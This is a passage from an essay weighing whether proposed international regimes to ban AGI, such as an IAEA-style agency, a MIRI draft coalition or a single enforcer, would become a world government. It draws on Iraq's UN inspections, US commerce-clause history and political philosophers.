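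The argument that such a regime would be a world government is strongest if there is a single enforcer. It would have to be able to defeat any country that resisted the ban. Other countries might keep their armies, but only because the enforcer allowed it, much as a shop's guards may use force only because the state allows it. The enforcer's power also could not be confined to AI, because a force that can break into a defended data center can also break into a parliament. Only its own rules and intentions would stop it from taking over taxation or courts.

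Iraq shows how enforcement on one subject can spread to others even when several countries share control. After the 1991 war, a UN mandate to search for banned weapons grew into supervision of most of Iraq's foreign trade. The Security Council kept trade sanctions in place to make Iraq cooperate with the inspectors. From 1996 Iraq could sell oil legally only if the money went into an account that the UN controlled. A Security Council committee reviewed Iraq's imports, and its members held up billions of dollars' worth of goods, including water and electrical equipment, partly because weapons makers might have used them.

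A mandate to prevent AGI could widen in a similar way without any change of purpose. If algorithms improved threefold a year, inspectors would have to cut the MIRI draft's 16-chip limit to a third of its level each year to prevent the same capability. That limit is equivalent to 50 to 160 home PCs, so it would fall to a single PC in about 3.5 to 4.6 years, or 35 to 46 years if research slowed to a tenth of its former pace. The regime would then regulate every household with a PC.

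The definition of forbidden research could expand too. Scher and colleagues write that the restrictions may eventually extend to other approaches to AI if those seem likely to lead to ASI. If Steven Byrnes is right about brain-like AGI, some neuroscience would come under review. Officials could also end up running a large part of economic policy, because exemptions from the training limits would let them decide which industries may use a general-purpose technology, and a cap on chip production would let them decide how much of it there will be.

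Governments have stretched single powers this far before. In 1942 the US Supreme Court decided that Congress's power to regulate commerce between the states covered Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer who had grown more wheat than his quota allowed and said he had meant to use the extra on his own farm. The court reasoned that if many farmers did the same, they would together affect the national market. An inspectorate could make an even simpler argument for controlling a hobbyist's AI experiment, since it believes that one success would be enough to defeat the ban.

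Many people in the 1940s thought that controlling the atomic bomb required a world government. Atomic scientists lobbied for international control of atomic energy as a main function of a world federation. In 1946 Albert Einstein called for a government with a clear constitution, approved by governments and nations, that would settle conflicts between countries by judicial decision and have sole control of offensive weapons. The bomb made world government more urgent to Einstein, but he had supported the idea before the bomb existed. His appeal is therefore weaker evidence that controlling the bomb required a world government than if he had reached that conclusion by starting from the technical problem.

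The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr was sympathetic to global reform but thought that a world government created before its people shared a social and cultural basis would need authoritarian methods to rule. A ban on AGI could soon run into this problem. Many researchers and governments do not believe that AGI would kill everyone, so the regime would have to coerce people who saw no reason for it to exist.

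### The case that states would remain states

A ban on AGI would leave national governments in charge of pensions, schools, hospitals, roads, courts and armies, which take up most of their time and money. The earlier estimate of 10,000 resident inspectors for the world's data centers is less than a third of the number of police officers in New York City. A body of that size could monitor a technology, but it could not collect taxes or keep order anywhere.

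Iraq also supports this side, because the UN inspected the country without governing it. In the spring of 1991, as the Iraqi government accepted the terms that brought in the inspectors, it was using its army to crush uprisings in the north and south. The UN could hold up a shipment of pumps, but the government went on taxing, jailing and killing its citizens throughout the years of inspection.

Philosophers have long argued that sovereignty can be divided. Even Hobbes considered leagues of states lawful and useful for as long as they lasted. Debra Satz calls the choice between today's system of states and an all-powerful world state a false dilemma. By Pogge's standard, a regime that controlled only AGI would have one of the powers of a world government, just as a central bank has one of the powers of a national government.

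The comparison with a central bank fits a treaty organisation better than a single enforcer. A legislature can change the law that governs a central bank, and the bank has no soldiers. Sovereignty stays divided only if somebody can keep each part within its limits. States could limit an inspectorate that relied on their money, police and armies, but not an enforcer that could defeat them all.

The planners of 1946 hoped to control atomic energy without a full world government. Their Atomic Development Authority would have left countries to govern themselves in other respects, even with Baruch's demand for punishments that no country could veto. The Authority was never built, so it offers no evidence on whether a strong body with one subject stays confined to it. Soviet leaders treated Western proposals for a world federation as attempts to impose "American monopolistic capitalism". A country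 that expects to be outvoted can see an institution as foreign rule even if its sponsors regard it as a neutral agency. Peru or India might see the MIRI coalition that way.

Wendt's definition undermines part of this case, because countries in his world state would also keep their own economies and local politics. A ban on AGI would not create a world state by his definition because countries would remain free to go to war. Under the MIRI coalition, the United States and China would still point nuclear missiles at each other, and other countries could fight without asking anyone's permission. They would have handed over sovereignty on AI but not on security in general.

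This defence is weaker for an enforcer with overwhelming AI. The enforcer would have good reasons to stop wars, because fighting could destroy monitored sites, drive out inspectors and tempt the losing side to build forbidden AI. Preventing conflict between great powers is also on Bostrom's list of what global governance must be able to do. An enforcer that at first controlled only AI might therefore take control of war as well, to protect the ban.

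The political scientist Daniel Deudney offers the best-developed alternative to a world state. He earlier argued that weapons of mass destruction make states as vulnerable as individuals without a government, and so give them the same reason to submit to a common power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he now considers a top-down world state impractical and conceptually dead. He instead proposes a "negarchic" order, in which states restrain one another through mutual obligations and none rules the rest.

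The MIRI draft includes some of this mutual restraint, since its two leaders check each other and can each block the Council. But most countries would accept restraints without being able to restrain the leaders. Mutual restraint also requires time to respond to violations. If one country could break out in about a day with 10,000 H100s and gain a decisive advantage, its partners might not have that time. Deudney's approach would therefore suit a world with few AI chips much better than one in which countries keep large stocks of them under guard.

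### What follows for each design

An IAEA-type agency is not a world government. It could become one on nuclear matters if countries lost the right to leave and the agency gained a force whose use nobody could veto.

The MIRI coalition would be an arms-control treaty with unusually intrusive inspections for the United States and China, but close to a government on AI for the other 191 members of the UN. Those countries could not escape the ban, and could vote on it only if the United States and China let them join the Council. The coalition would not be a singleton, because the two leading countries would remain rivals on almost everything else.

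Giving other countries seats and vetoes would make the coalition more like Deudney's order and less like a government run by two countries, but it would also weaken the ban. If each member approved 90% of justified actions, as in the earlier table, the share of those actions that went ahead would fall from 81% with two vetoes to 35% with ten and 12% with twenty. A court that could overturn decisions, or a rule that national parliaments must approve any widening of restricted research, would limit the Council while interfering less with routine inspections. But these checks could cause dangerous delays if someone discovered a much cheaper way to train AI.

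Other changes would move the coalition towards world government. A remote switch in most of the world's AI chips would give the Council its own means of coercion without an army. A standing strike force would do so more obviously. If the two leaders gave up their vetoes so that neither could protect a secret project, the inspectorate would have authority over them as well.

A single enforcer after a pivotal act would meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton as long as nobody could threaten it, since it could control taxes and territory. It would be a state only if its subjects accepted it as legitimate. Wendt excludes groups such as armed gangs that hold power by violence alone, and says that only a society's members can make its government legitimate. At first, the enforcer would therefore be closer to a gang than to a government. But Wendt accepts that people have regarded monarchies and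 even charismatic dictatorships as legitimate, so the enforcer could become a world state if people came to accept it.

The enforcer would still be a world government if it chose not to use its power. The philosopher Philip Pettit counts people as dominated if somebody has arbitrary power to interfere in their lives, and by that standard an enforcer who never interfered would still dominate everyone. To stop being a world government, the enforcer would have to lose the ability to interfere, for example by dividing control of its AI among parties that did not trust one another. Nobody could rule through an AI that could only destroy large GPU clusters and that nobody could redirect. But in Yudkowsky's version of the act, the ban lasts until an "unlock", and whoever controlled the unlock would decide for everyone when AGI could exist.

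The High-tech Panopticon would require a world government unless every country chose to run its own system, because under Bostrom's argument no country can be exempt when one person can kill billions.

The MIRI coalition could become the same kind of regime if AGI came to require much less computing. While a violator needs thousands of chips, the two leading countries can monitor each other's large sites and leave each other's citizens alone. Once a home PC is enough, each would need assurance about every household in the other country. Neither could then keep its veto, because a country that could refuse searches of its own households could shelter a project the ban is meant to prevent.
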